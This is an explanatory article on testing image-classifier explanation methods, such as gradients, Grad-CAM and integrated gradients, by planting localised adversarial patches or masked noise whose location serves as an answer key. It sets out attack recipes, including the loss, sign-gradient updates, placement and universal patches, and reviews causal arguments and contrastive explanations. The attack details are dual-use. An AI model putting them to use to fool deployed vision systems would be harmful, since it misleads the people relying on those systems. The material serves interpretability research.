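# Localised adversarial attacks as a test of whether explanation methods find true causes

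## How a localised attack becomes a test for explanations

An explanation method for a neural network scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the network's output. For images, the scores are usually shown as a heat map laid over the image, with warm colours where they are high. People who build or audit networks hope to use heat maps to find faults in a model, or to satisfy regulators who demand explanations.

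An explanation method's scores are hard to check on an ordinary photograph, because nobody knows which pixels decided the output. A researcher can get around this by picking a small region of the image, recording its position, and altering the pixels there until the network gives a wrong answer. Those changes caused the wrong answer, so a good explanation method should mark that region in its heat map for that answer.

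### Why a convincing heat map can be wrong

Most work on this test concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image x, represented as a long list of pixel values, and returns one number, called a logit, for each class it can predict, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Training adjusts the network's millions of internal weights until the predictions match the labels on a large set of examples, but it doesn't produce rules that a person could read.

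Many explanation methods, and nearly all attacks, rely on the gradient, the list of rates at which an output changes as each input value changes slightly. For a toy model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). For a real network, a single backward pass computes the gradient of one class's logit with respect to every pixel, and the sizes of the gradient's entries form a simple heat map. Saliency methods compute their scores from gradients or from the network's internal activations. Occlusion methods cover or remove parts of the image and record how the output changes.

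Looking at heat maps is a poor way to judge the methods that produce them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of several networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method that combines gradients with the activations of a late layer. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even after every layer had been randomised. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which uses neither the model nor its training data, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heat maps because both showed outlines already present in the photograph, such as a bird's.

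*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports of many kinds of explanation method, not only heat maps, producing plausible results for networks with random weights. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain of a dead salmon. A random network is a useful control, but it can only expose a method that ignores the model. Grad-CAM passes this test, so its maps depend on the weights, but they may still mark the wrong pixels.

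Heat maps that mark the same tumour can differ a great deal in how well they show what a classifier relies on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven explanation methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. In the malignant case it displays, every method that explains one particular class marked the lesion. The paper also tested each method by removing patches from every test scan, highest-scored first, and tracking the network's confidence, which should fall quickly if those patches matter. The area under the confidence curve (lower is better) was 0.512 when patches were removed in random order, 0.336 with Grad-CAM and about 0.445 with another method, GMAR.

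The removal test has its own weakness, because how the patches are removed can determine whether it finds any difference between methods. Those figures come from switching the patches off inside the network. When Poolpol and colleagues painted the patches black instead in the same experiment, all the class-specific methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and the random order scored 0.355.

Another option is to have people outline the parts of the image they consider relevant and to score the heat map against the outline. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, call this tempting but reject it because networks and people can reach their answers in very different ways. If a network recognises cows by the grass behind them, a heat map that marks the grass is correct, but scoring it against a human outline of the cow would count it as a failure.

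### The recipe

The best evidence that networks and people differ so much comes from adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack is a change to an input that is computed to make the model give a wrong output but would not mislead a person. The source class is the class the model gave the clean image, and the target class is the wrong class the attacker wants. An attack is localised if the attacker may change only a set of pixels fixed in advance, called the attacked region.

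Two groups saw that such an attack could test explanation methods. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash presented theirs as "a controlled setting to measure the accuracy of interpretation algorithms" in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, a 2018 preprint that appeared at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2019. Göpfert and colleagues published theirs in 2019. Neither paper cites the other, so the two groups appear to have had the idea independently. Göpfert's group wanted to rank three common methods. Subramanya's group focused on Grad-CAM, partly because it had done well on the checks with random weights, and spent most of their effort on patches trained to stay out of its heat maps.

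An earlier paper, *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), came close to this test. It placed small adversarial squares in photographs and found that the gradients were mostly not strongest in the squares. *LaVAN* interpreted this to mean that the network did not register the square as the source of the error. The test relies on a different inference, that because the square is the cause, gradients are an unreliable guide to causes.

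In its general form the test runs as follows.

1. Choose a mask m, a grid the size of the image with the value 1 at every pixel of the attacked region and 0 everywhere else. The mask will later serve as the answer key.
2. Choose a target class t, preferably at random from all the wrong classes.
3. Search for pixel values z such that the classifier assigns the combined image x′ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + z ⊙ m to class t. The sign ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so where m is 0 the original pixel survives, and where m is 1 the new pixel takes its place.
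4. Throw the example away if the search fails.
5. Compute the heat map of x′ for class t and measure how well it agrees with m.

The heat map in the last step has to be the one for the target class. In an example from Subramanya and colleagues, a patch in the corner of an image makes the classifier label a French bulldog as a soccer ball. A heat map for "French bulldog" should still mark the dog, because the dog supplies whatever support that class has left. Only the heat map for "soccer ball" tests whether the explanation method identifies the patch as the cause.

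The search in step 3 is ordinary optimisation. It needs a loss, a number that gets smaller as the image gets closer to what the attacker wants, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy of the target class:

ℓ(z) = −log p(t | x ⊙ (1 − m) + z ⊙ m)

Here p(t | …) is the probability that the network gives to the target class. If that probability is one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9, and at 99 per cent it is about 0.01. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout. Only z changes, by the rule

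z ← clip( z − η · sign(∂ℓ/∂z) )

In each round, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels in the region, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the same small amount η in the direction that lowers the loss. It then clips any value that has left the range of a valid image. Subramanya's group started from random pixels and ran 750 rounds with η at 0.005. If black is 0 and white is 1, a pixel needs 200 such steps to cross the whole range, so 750 rounds are more than enough to turn the random pixels into any pattern.

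The rule is a version of projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard attack for testing how robust a network is. There, the attack raises the loss of the correct class and, after each step, projects the image back onto a set of permitted images, usually those in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. The patch attack's permitted set is much larger because it allows any valid pixel value inside the region.

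Step 4 shapes the sample by discarding failed attacks. With a patch over 8 per cent of the image, Subramanya's group reached the target class on 99.98 per cent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so it had almost nothing to discard. Göpfert's group used 112 of its own photographs, to ensure that none had been in the network's training data, and attacked up to ten regions in each. This produced 608 usable examples out of a possible 1,120. The group's results on explanation methods therefore cover only regions where the attack succeeded.

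### Replacing pixels and adding noise

An adversarial patch replaces all the pixels in one region of an image, with no limit on how visible the change is. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced it as a physical attack in *Adversarial Patch*. They printed a brightly coloured round sticker and placed it on a table beside a banana, which changed a network's classification from banana, with 97 per cent confidence, to toaster, with 99 per cent confidence.

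A localised noise attack adds noise to part of a picture without replacing the original content. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, write the attacked image as x + N ⊙ M, where x is the original image, N the noise and M the mask. In the projected gradient version, the projection keeps every entry of N within a small cap ε after each step. Göpfert's group used an attack of this kind, which repeatedly takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, and confined it to one segment of the photograph. In their lead example, noise on a single blossom changes the network's classification from "flower" to "wolf spider", though the blossom still looks like a blossom.

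Papers don't always follow this distinction when naming attacks. The N in *LaVAN* stands for noise, but the paper's formula replaces pixels by multiplying the original by (1 − m), so the result is a patch in the sense used here.

A patch replaces whatever the region contained, so it adds new pixels and removes the old ones at the same time. Noise keeps the old content, but the heat map then has to highlight a region that may look no different from its surroundings. The patch's visibility could make it easier to find for reasons that have little to do with how the network reached its prediction, since several saliency methods respond to strong edges anyway.

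### One image or many, one class or any

The recipe above makes a new patch for each photograph. These patches can be small, but they can fail if moved even slightly. Karmon and colleagues attacked single images with a square of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2 per cent of the picture, and found that shifting the finished square by one pixel made the classifier predict the original class again with high confidence. Cropping or rescaling an image between the attack and the explanation can therefore undo the attack, so researchers have to check the prediction again on the exact image they give the explanation method.

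A universal attack works on images the attacker has never used. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, had shown that one faint pattern spread over the whole picture could mislead a network on most natural images. Brown's group carried the idea over to patches by changing what the optimisation maximises:

average over x, l and r of log p( t | A(p, x, l, r) )

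The operator A rotates and scales the patch p by r, then pastes it into image x at location l. The patch can't depend on any particular background because the average runs over many images, locations and transformations. However, Brown and colleagues note that a universal patch must cover far more of the image than an attack made for one image and one location. Karmon reads their results as showing that a patch must cover about 10 per cent of the image to succeed in about 90 per cent of cases.

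Karmon's group also trained universal squares covering 2 per cent of the image, for one known network and without rotation or scaling. With pixel values kept in the normal range, the target class was the network's top prediction in 74 per cent of trials. Many of these squares looked like small versions of the target class, with fur or eyes in the appropriate places. Universal patches therefore need some care when used in the test. An explanation method that marks a miniature tiger cat as the reason for "tiger cat" is doing something close to ordinary object recognition, and may do worse on a patch that looks like static.

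A universal patch is more convenient, however, because it needs training only once. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) supplies a ready-made set of patches, optimised against several networks together so that they also work on others, and later studies have downloaded the set instead of training their own.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one chosen class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. For the untargeted case, Subramanya's group lowered the probability of the source class to one in a thousand, the level of a random guess among the ImageNet classes, without specifying which class should replace it. Karmon's single-image squares, which in this experiment could take values outside the normal pixel range, show how much easier the untargeted task is. They produced the target class with at least 90 per cent confidence in 79 per cent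 of attempts, made it the top class in 91 per cent, and displaced the source class from the top in 98 per cent.

A targeted attack makes a better test than an untargeted one. If an untargeted patch on a photograph of a bulldog only lowers the score for "bulldog", the model may well predict another breed instead. The evidence for that breed lies in the dog's body, so a heat map that marks the dog could be correct. A target class drawn at random from ImageNet's 999 wrong classes will seldom have much support in the photograph outside the patch. Calling the patched region the cause still requires a separate argument.

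### Why an attack on the whole image supplies no answer key

Most adversarial attacks change every pixel slightly, so m is 1 everywhere in the recipe's notation. Any heat map then lies entirely inside the attacked region, so comparing the two cannot reveal a wrong explanation.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used such attacks for a different test in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They found changes too faint to notice that drastically altered the heat map without changing the predicted label. This may mean that the explanation methods failed, but Subramanya's group argue that the faint change may instead have strengthened the evidence for the same label elsewhere in the picture. The network would then be relying on different pixels, and the new heat map would be correct to show them. We can't tell the two cases apart without a record of where the decisive change took place.

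Subramanya's group also ran a whole-image version of their attack, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 255. They reported the results for completeness, but cautioned that these do not necessarily show the explanation to be wrong. Confining the attack to a mask removes this ambiguity, because the attacked and clean images are identical outside the mask.

### Choosing the place and the size

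Studies differ in where they place the attacked region. Subramanya's group put a 64 by 64 pixel patch in the top-left corner of images 224 pixels wide, so that it would not overlap the main object, and moved it to the top-right corner for two further networks. Karmon's group also kept to the corners. Göpfert's group instead used a segmentation program to divide each photograph by colour and attacked the largest segments one at a time. Unlike a fixed corner, this puts the same photograph in the test several times with a different right answer each time, so a method that always marks the most prominent object can't do well by luck.

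The patch's position also affects whether the attack works at all. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) provide the most detailed measurements in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, where they built the PatchMap benchmark from the ten patches of *ImageNet-Patch*. They moved each patch across ImageNet validation images in steps of two pixels, at three sizes, and recorded the prediction of a standard network, ResNet-50, at each position. The complete grid for all images would have some 19 billion positions. They report about 110 million runs, a small fraction of the grid but far more than in earlier studies of placement. They count any change of label as a success, even if the new label is not the target class. For two of the patches on ResNet-50, the table compares the share of images for which at least one position worked with the success rate at a random position.

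| Side of patch | Share of image | "Plate": some place works | "Plate": random place | "Electric guitar": some place works | "Electric guitar": random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5.0% | 84% | 39% | 94% | 32% |
| 25 pixels | 1.2% | 79% | 19% | 82% | 19% |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | 69% | not given | 71% | not given |

The gap is large, and it grows as the patch shrinks. Part of it must come from the number of tries, since an image that is already close to a change of label needs only one lucky spot among thousands. The measure also doesn't separate the effect of the patch's pattern from the effect of covering something up. Still, comparisons of simple placement rules show that position clearly matters. Kimhi and colleagues used a second network to find the part of the picture most likely to belong to an object and put the patch there. For the 50-pixel "plate" patch, this raised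 success by six or seven percentage points over random placement on each of four ordinarily trained networks. On ResNet-50, success reached 46 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the best of four fixed positions, which was near the centre.

Patches work best on the object, which complicates the explanation test because there they hide evidence for the source class as well as adding evidence for another. If the label changes because the patch hides the object, we learn little about the effect of the patch's own pixels. Placing the patch in a corner makes the cause of the change clearer but weakens the attack, at least for ready-made patches. Optimising a new patch for each image and location largely solves this, as the near-perfect success of Subramanya's corner patches indicates. Testers who download patches instead will have to discard many failed attacks, and should report where the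 successful patches were placed.

The size of the region involves a similar trade-off. A larger region is easier to attack, but an explanation is also more likely to highlight it by chance. A heat map with the same score everywhere would put 8.2 per cent of its total inside Subramanya's patch, and that share grows in proportion to the patch's area. A small region may be too small for the attack to succeed, especially if the attack uses capped noise. Reddy and Gujral ran projected gradient descent with a cap of 0.02 on a central region of varying size. It changed the prediction for all of their images when the region covered the whole picture or three quarters of it, for 84 per cent at one half, and for 36 per cent at one quarter. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which penalises large changes without capping them, succeeded on 72 per cent at one quarter. The cap probably explains the difference,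 but the exact figures may not carry over to other settings because they used only 50 images and a single network.

How conspicuous the region is also matters. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that planted structures which stand out visually, such as artificial lesions pasted into medical scans, may inflate the scores of explanation methods, and it calls for benchmarks whose planted features match the surrounding image statistics. A garish square in the corner of a photograph is far from meeting this standard. Capped noise comes closer, although it also adds its own texture and, according to Reddy and Gujral's figures, needs a much larger region to work.

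## When the attacked region is the cause of the prediction

Researchers who test explanation methods with localised attacks usually treat it as obvious that the attacked region caused the wrong prediction. Göpfert and colleagues call such regions the cause "by design", and Subramanya and colleagues conclude that a reliable explanation method "should definitely highlight the patch region". The argument behind both statements is mostly sound, but it needs a further premise about what an explanation is for, and it supports a weaker claim than the word "cause" may suggest.

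### The argument step by step

1. The attacked image differs from the clean image only inside the attacked region.
2. The classifier gives the two images different classes.
3. So whatever changed the prediction lies inside the region.
4. So a correct explanation of the new prediction must mark the region.

Steps 1 to 3 hold by construction. Putting the clean pixels back into the attacked image x′ gives x′ ⊙ (1 − m) + x ⊙ m, which is the clean image x. A trained classifier in ordinary use returns the same output for the same input, so it predicts the source class again. This is true regardless of how the network works internally, and can fail only if something else, such as rescaling, also changed the image.

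Philosophers and lawyers call an event a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies this idea to networks by treating every pixel as a variable and the predicted class as a further variable that depends on all of them. A classifier can be rerun with some pixels changed in a fraction of a second, whereas nobody can rerun history with one event removed to test what caused a fire or a war.

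The result of a but-for test depends on what replaces the thing removed. Chockler and Halpern use a definition of "actual cause" from earlier work by Halpern and Judea Pearl. Apart from a clause about minimal size, it counts a set of pixels as a cause if some other values for those pixels would have changed the output. The attacked region isn't special by this standard. Patch attacks succeed on nearly every image, so an attacker could probably change the prediction from "soccer ball" to "toaster" by putting a second patch in the opposite corner. The ordinary pixels now in that corner would then also count as a cause of "soccer ball". The attacked region stands out only because the test always replaces pixels with their values from the clean photograph, which makes the causal claim a comparison between two particular images.

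### What the last step takes for granted

Step 4 moves from the network to explanations, and it doesn't follow from the first three steps alone. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that there is still no consensus on what saliency maps are meant to show. One user may want to know which pixels to alter now, another which pixels support the predicted class, and another why the prediction differs from an earlier one. The right heat map may differ for each user.

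The closest thing to the missing premise is Sensitivity(a), an axiom from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). If an input and a baseline (a reference input) differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive a nonzero score. The axiom becomes step 4 if we treat the whole attacked region as one feature and the clean image as the baseline.

Plain gradients violate the axiom. The paper's example is the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2. But the function is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the gradient at 2 is zero. This correctly describes the effect of small changes near 2, but it doesn't explain why the output is 1 and not 0.

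The test is informative only if the explanation method has to work without the clean image. Integrated gradients, which the same paper proposes, shows why. It scores a pixel by multiplying the pixel's difference from a baseline by the average gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input. If the clean image is the baseline, every pixel outside the attacked region has a difference of zero and so a score of zero. All of the score then falls inside the region, whatever the network computes.

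Research on how people explain things helps clarify when step 4 is justified. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) distinguishes asking why P happened rather than Q in a single situation from asking why P happened in one situation when Q happened in another. He illustrates the role of comparison with the philosopher Germund Hesslow's example of a barn fire. Oxygen, dry hay and a dropped cigarette all helped cause the fire, but most people would accept the cigarette as the explanation because other barns also contain oxygen and dry hay and have not burned.

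Only the attacked region can explain why the network predicts "soccer ball" for this image but "French bulldog" for the clean one, because nothing else differs between them. A full explanation of the "soccer ball" prediction on its own may include other parts of the picture, just as a full explanation of a fire would include the oxygen. The mask marks the difference between the two images, whereas most heat maps are computed from the attacked image alone. Similarly, gradients in *LaVAN* that mostly miss the adversarial square are misleading only to someone who takes them to show what changed the prediction.

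### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The region caused the prediction" can mean at least four things:

- the region made the difference between the two predictions;
- the region is sufficient by itself to produce the target class;
- the region is the only part of the image that contributes to the target class;
- every pixel in the region matters.

The construction guarantees only that the region made the difference, not that it was sufficient for the prediction. An example from Chockler and Halpern shows that either can hold without the other. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest. If one match is enough to burn the forest down, neither passes the but-for test, because the other would have burned it anyway. This is called overdetermination. If the fire needs both matches, each passes the test although neither is sufficient, and the two are joint causes.

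*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) discusses an old idea that covers both cases, namely that a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient as a whole. A patch can be a cause in this sense even if the set must also include part of the surrounding photograph.

### Whether a patch works without its surroundings

Brown and colleagues made the strongest claim about sufficiency when they wrote that their patches cause classifiers to "ignore the other items in the scene". If every patch did this, every patch would produce the target class wherever it was pasted. But the squares that Karmon and colleagues made for a single image stop working after a one-pixel shift, and they failed on other photographs unless a border of the original photograph was copied with them. The paper gives the border as about 25 per cent on each side, which is about ten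 pixels if the percentage refers to the width of the square.

The one-pixel shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because unattacked photographs can also change class when they move by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that this happened nearly 30 per cent of the time in some of their settings. They attribute this to subsampling, in which several layers keep only about every second value. A pattern that moves by one pixel then lines up differently with the grid of values that are kept. Karmon's square may have failed because it lost its alignment with this grid rather than with the photograph. Shifting the patch and the photograph together by one pixel would help to separate the two explanations, but Karmon's group doesn't report such a control.

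If alignment with the grid were the only problem, including a border from the old photograph shouldn't have helped. It did help, which suggests that the pixels around the square were part of what produced the target class. The paper gives no success rates for these attempts, so we don't know how often the border was needed.

Universal patches come closer to being sufficient. Karmon's group trained 14 squares on many images and locations, with pixel values free to leave the normal range. On average, a square gave the target class at least 90 per cent confidence at 83 per cent of the possible locations in a test image. The background still affected the result. Among the squares restricted to normal pixel values, the one for "baseball" gave that class an average score above 0.9 on most kinds of photograph but only 0.18 on pictures of academic gowns. The one for "volcano" stayed well below 0.5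 on most kinds. Brown's larger patches may do better, but it is too strong to say that patches in general make a classifier "ignore" the rest of the image.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, found a similar contrast with noise spread over the whole image. They ran an image, some adversarial noise and the sum of the two through a network separately, then measured how closely the logits for the image and for the noise correlated with those for the sum. With universal noise trained for the class "sea lion", the sum's logits correlated closely with the noise's and hardly at all with the image's. With noise made for that one image, the noise's logits correlated only weakly with the sum's, although the attack still worked. The researchers concluded that such noise forms recognisable features only in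 combination with its image. Their main comparison used a single photograph and no patches, so it supports Karmon's finding only indirectly.

A region can be sufficient for a prediction when the rest of the picture is masked but not when more of the picture is visible, so any claim of sufficiency also has to specify what fills the rest. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, search for a smallest set of pixels that still gets the original class when everything else is masked. In one photograph of a ladybug, they found a small set that was enough for "ladybug". When they uncovered a few more pixels of the same photograph (the paper gives the number as 10 in one place and 20 in another), the prediction changed to "eft", a young newt. The full photograph is again classified as "ladybug".

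*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) describes a defence that includes a practical way to check whether a region is sufficient to cause a prediction. The defence cuts a suspicious region out of an image, pastes it onto a set of clean images, and counts how often the network predicts the suspicious class again. Because a large region could disrupt predictions just by covering things up, the defence also pastes an inert pattern, such as random noise, in the same shape. The same control would be useful when testing explanations, because restoring the clean pixels can't show whether a patch worked through what it added or what it hid. A patch made for one image would probably fail the pasting check, even though it changed the prediction in its own image.

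### What the rest of the picture contributes

Göpfert's group admits that the attacked region need not be the only contributor to the prediction. All three methods it tested marked some pixels outside the region, which the group says is to be expected. The network's prediction depends on the whole image, and the attack only switches the label, so pixels outside the region "can still contribute to both" labels.

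The choice of target class probably affects how much the pixels outside the attacked region contribute to the prediction. Göpfert's group used "wolf spider" for every attack, including the one on a photograph of flowers, where the leaves and stems might themselves support a spider class. The group suggests that better understanding how classes relate could help testers build examples in which the outside pixels matter less.

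Outside pixels can also lower the network's confidence in the prediction. In a photograph of a washbasin, Kelly and Chockler isolated a set of pixels that was both sufficient and necessary for the class. The network gave "washbasin" a confidence of about 0.76 from that set alone, but only 0.6 from the full photograph, so some of the remaining pixels must have lowered the confidence. The bulldog's body presumably lowers the confidence for "soccer ball" in the same way.

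For these reasons, a heat map can put some of its score outside the attacked region and still be correct. A map that gives the region no score is suspect, because the network would not have made the prediction without the attack.

### Why some of the attacked pixels may not matter

Each round of the attack changes every pixel in the patch by the same amount, even those with little influence on the prediction. In a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, all 4,096 are likely to differ from the clean image, but a tester could probably restore many of them and the model would still predict the target class.

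Under the minimal-size clause in the definition of actual cause, a set of pixels isn't a cause if a smaller part of it would pass the same test. The attacked region therefore always contains an actual cause but will often be larger than one. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) uses a related idea to give each pixel a degree of responsibility, which is zero if the pixel belongs to none of the minimal sufficient sets.

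The prediction may also be overdetermined, meaning that two parts of a patch are each enough to keep the target class on top, so restoring either one alone changes nothing. Natural images often have this kind of redundancy. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a photograph of a cat, in which the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur might each be enough for the label. A method that marks only one of these parts in a patch has found a real cause, even though it leaves most of the mask unmarked. In one passage, Subramanya's group asks only that the heat map highlight "some patch pixels", and the causal argument does not justify a stricter requirement.

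### Raising one class and lowering another

A patch can change the prediction by lowering the source class's logit and raising the target class's logit at the same time, but a heat map for the target class shows only the second effect. Suppose a network gives a clean photograph a logit of 10 for the source class and 2 for the target class, and a patch changes these to 5 and 6. All other classes stay lower throughout.

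| | Source logit | Target logit | Target minus source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Patched image | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Change | −5 | +4 | +9 |

The target class was 8 points behind the source class and is now 1 point ahead. If these were the only two classes, its probability would have risen from 0.03 per cent to 73 per cent. Raising the target class contributed 4 points of the 9-point swing, and lowering the source class contributed 5. The two changes are joint causes, because neither would have been enough alone. Raising the target class to 6 would have left it behind the source class at 10, and lowering the source class to 5 would have left it ahead of the target class at 2.

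A heat map for the target class explains only the target logit, so it misses more than half of the swing. If one half of the patch only lowered the source logit, the map would not highlight that half, which is correct for the target logit. A separate map for the source class may not help either, because some methods, such as Grad-CAM, discard negative values and so would not show pixels that count against the source class.

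The numbers are invented, but attack objectives do reward lowering the source logit. Karmon's group searched for squares that maximise the target logit minus the source logit, which rewards raising the first and lowering the second equally. The cross-entropy loss in the standard recipe does much the same at first. Its derivative is p(t) − 1 with respect to the target logit and p(s) with respect to the source logit, where p(t) and p(s) are the probabilities of the two classes. At the start, p(t) is close to 0 and p(s) is often close to 1, so a small decrease in the source logit reduces the loss about as much as an equal increase in the target logit.

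The split of the 9 points into 4 and 5 is partly arbitrary, because the softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. If the network had added 5 to every logit of the patched image, the source class would have stayed at 10 and the target class would have risen from 2 to 11. The prediction and its confidence would have been the same, but the target class would have accounted for all 9 points. This is a good reason to explain the difference between the two logits instead of each one separately.

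### Explaining one class against another

A contrastive explanation explains why the network chose one class rather than another. The rejected class is called the foil. Miller gives the example of a program that identifies a bird as a crow. An ordinary explanation might point to its beak, feathers, wings and colour. But the beak and feathers don't explain why it isn't a magpie, because magpies have them too. A contrastive explanation would point to a difference between the two birds, such as the magpie's white markings.

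For a patched image, the natural foil is the source class, and the quantity to explain is the target logit minus the source logit. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) explain differences of this kind for ordinary photographs. They divide a network's internal activity into ten visual concepts per class and score each concept by its effect on the difference between two logits. They then split each score into support for the target class and suppression of the foil. In the invented example above, the patch as a whole would score 4 for support and 5 for suppression.

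Their results show how much a single-class explanation can leave out. When they compared "beagle" with "English foxhound", several concepts that raised the beagle logit also raised the foxhound logit, so much of their effect cancelled out. One concept extracted for beagles favoured the foxhound. When they compared "beagle" with "Rhodesian ridgeback", which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the same concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

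Many heat-map methods need only a small change to become contrastive. A tester can subtract the source class's gradient from the target class's gradient at every pixel, which gives the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. With Grad-CAM, the subtraction has to come before the step that discards negative values, because that step removes the evidence of suppression. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to contrastive questions by giving it gradients that represent the difference between the predicted class and a foil.

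In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), layer-wise relevance propagation produced practically the same heat map for "zebra" and "African elephant" in a picture that contained both animals. The contrastive version of the method marked only the zebra when explaining "zebra". If a method produces nearly the same map for every class, its map for the target class of a patched image gives little information about the patch.

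Explaining the target's probability instead of its logit also brings in a contrast. By the chain rule,

∇ log p(t) = Σₖ p(k) · (∇z(t) − ∇z(k))

where z(k) is the logit of class k, p(k) its probability, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sum compares the target class with every other class and gives the most weight to its likeliest rivals. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), which re-examined a method based on this idea, describes the result as a weighted contrastive explanation. With only the two classes of the invented example, the formula reduces to 0.27 · (∇z(t) − ∇z(s)), which is the plain contrast between target and source on a different scale.

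Even a perfect contrastive map may not match the mask. The map shows why the network scores "soccer ball" above "French bulldog" in the attacked image, and a round lamp in the background might raise the score for "soccer ball" both before and after the attack. The lamp would then belong in the map, although it did not contribute to the change of prediction.

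## How saliency and occlusion methods respond to an attacked region

Whether a heat map marks an adversarial patch depends on how the explanation method computes its scores. In an invented example used here to compare six common methods, a patch in the corner of a photograph makes a network predict "soccer ball" with a logit of 14. The patch contributes 12 points and the rest of the picture contributes 2, so a method that divided credit by contribution would give the patch six sevenths of the total, but several widely used methods can give it none.

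### Plain gradients

The simplest method uses the gradient itself as the heat map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the pixel in row i and column j the score

M(i, j) = max over c of |∂z(t) / ∂x(i, j, c)|

where z(t) is the logit of the target class and c runs over the three colour channels. They reasoned that, close to any particular image, a deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as its weights. A high score therefore marks a pixel that needs to be "changed the least to affect the class score the most".

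The gradient shows only what a small change would do now, so, as in the earlier ReLU example, it can be zero for the very thing that produced the output. Let a stand for the strength of the patch, which is 0 in the clean image and 3 in the attacked one, and let b stand for the evidence in the rest of the picture, which is 1 in both. Suppose the target logit is

z(t) = 12 · min(a, 1) + 2b

The patch can add at most 12 to the logit, which rises from 2 for the clean image to 14 for the attacked one. Increasing the patch's strength beyond 1 does not raise the logit further, an effect called saturation, so the gradient for the patch is 0 at the attacked image. The gradient for the rest of the picture is 2, so the heat map marks only the background.

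Saturation is common in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes scaling the brightness of ordinary photographs up from zero and recording the Inception network's output along the way. For most images, the output changed little after the pixels reached a fifth of their real brightness. The softmax function would flatten the probabilities anyway, but the logit of the top class flattened too.

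High confidence alone doesn't hide a patch from a gradient map. With only two classes, the gradient of the target's probability p(t) is p(t) · (1 − p(t)) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. At a probability of 99.98 per cent, this multiplier is about 0.0002, which makes the map very faint. But it scales every pixel's value equally, so the map looks the same once it is rescaled for display. The patch disappears only if the gradient of the logit difference has shrunk more for the patch than for the background.

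The attack may push the network towards that state, because it keeps adjusting the patch to raise the target's log-probability. If it reached a point where no small change to the patch could raise the log-probability further, the gradient would be zero at every patch pixel not already at the limit of its range. The attack doesn't adjust the pixels outside the patch. Real attacks usually stop earlier, so they probably weaken the gradient in the patch without eliminating it, but this may help explain why Karmon's group found that the gradients were mostly not strongest inside their adversarial squares.

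Gradient maps are also noisy, with high and low scores scattered among neighbouring pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested explanation methods on two-by-two grids of photographs from different classes. When they computed gradients at the input pixels, positive scores for a class were nearly as likely to fall outside its photograph as inside it.

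### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline r, usually a black image, to the attacked image x′. The score of pixel i is

IG(i) = (x′ᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂z(t)/∂xᵢ at r + α(x′ − r) dα

where α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the attacked image. In the invented case, a rises from 0 to 3 along this path and b from 0 to 1. The gradient for the patch is 12 during the first third of the path, until a reaches 1, and 0 after that. Its average is 4, and multiplying by the patch's total change of 3 gives a score of 12. The rest of the picture scores 1 × 2 = 2. The two scores add up to 14, the difference between the logits at the two ends. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls this property completeness and proves that integrated gradients always has it. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum of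 between 20 and 300 gradients.

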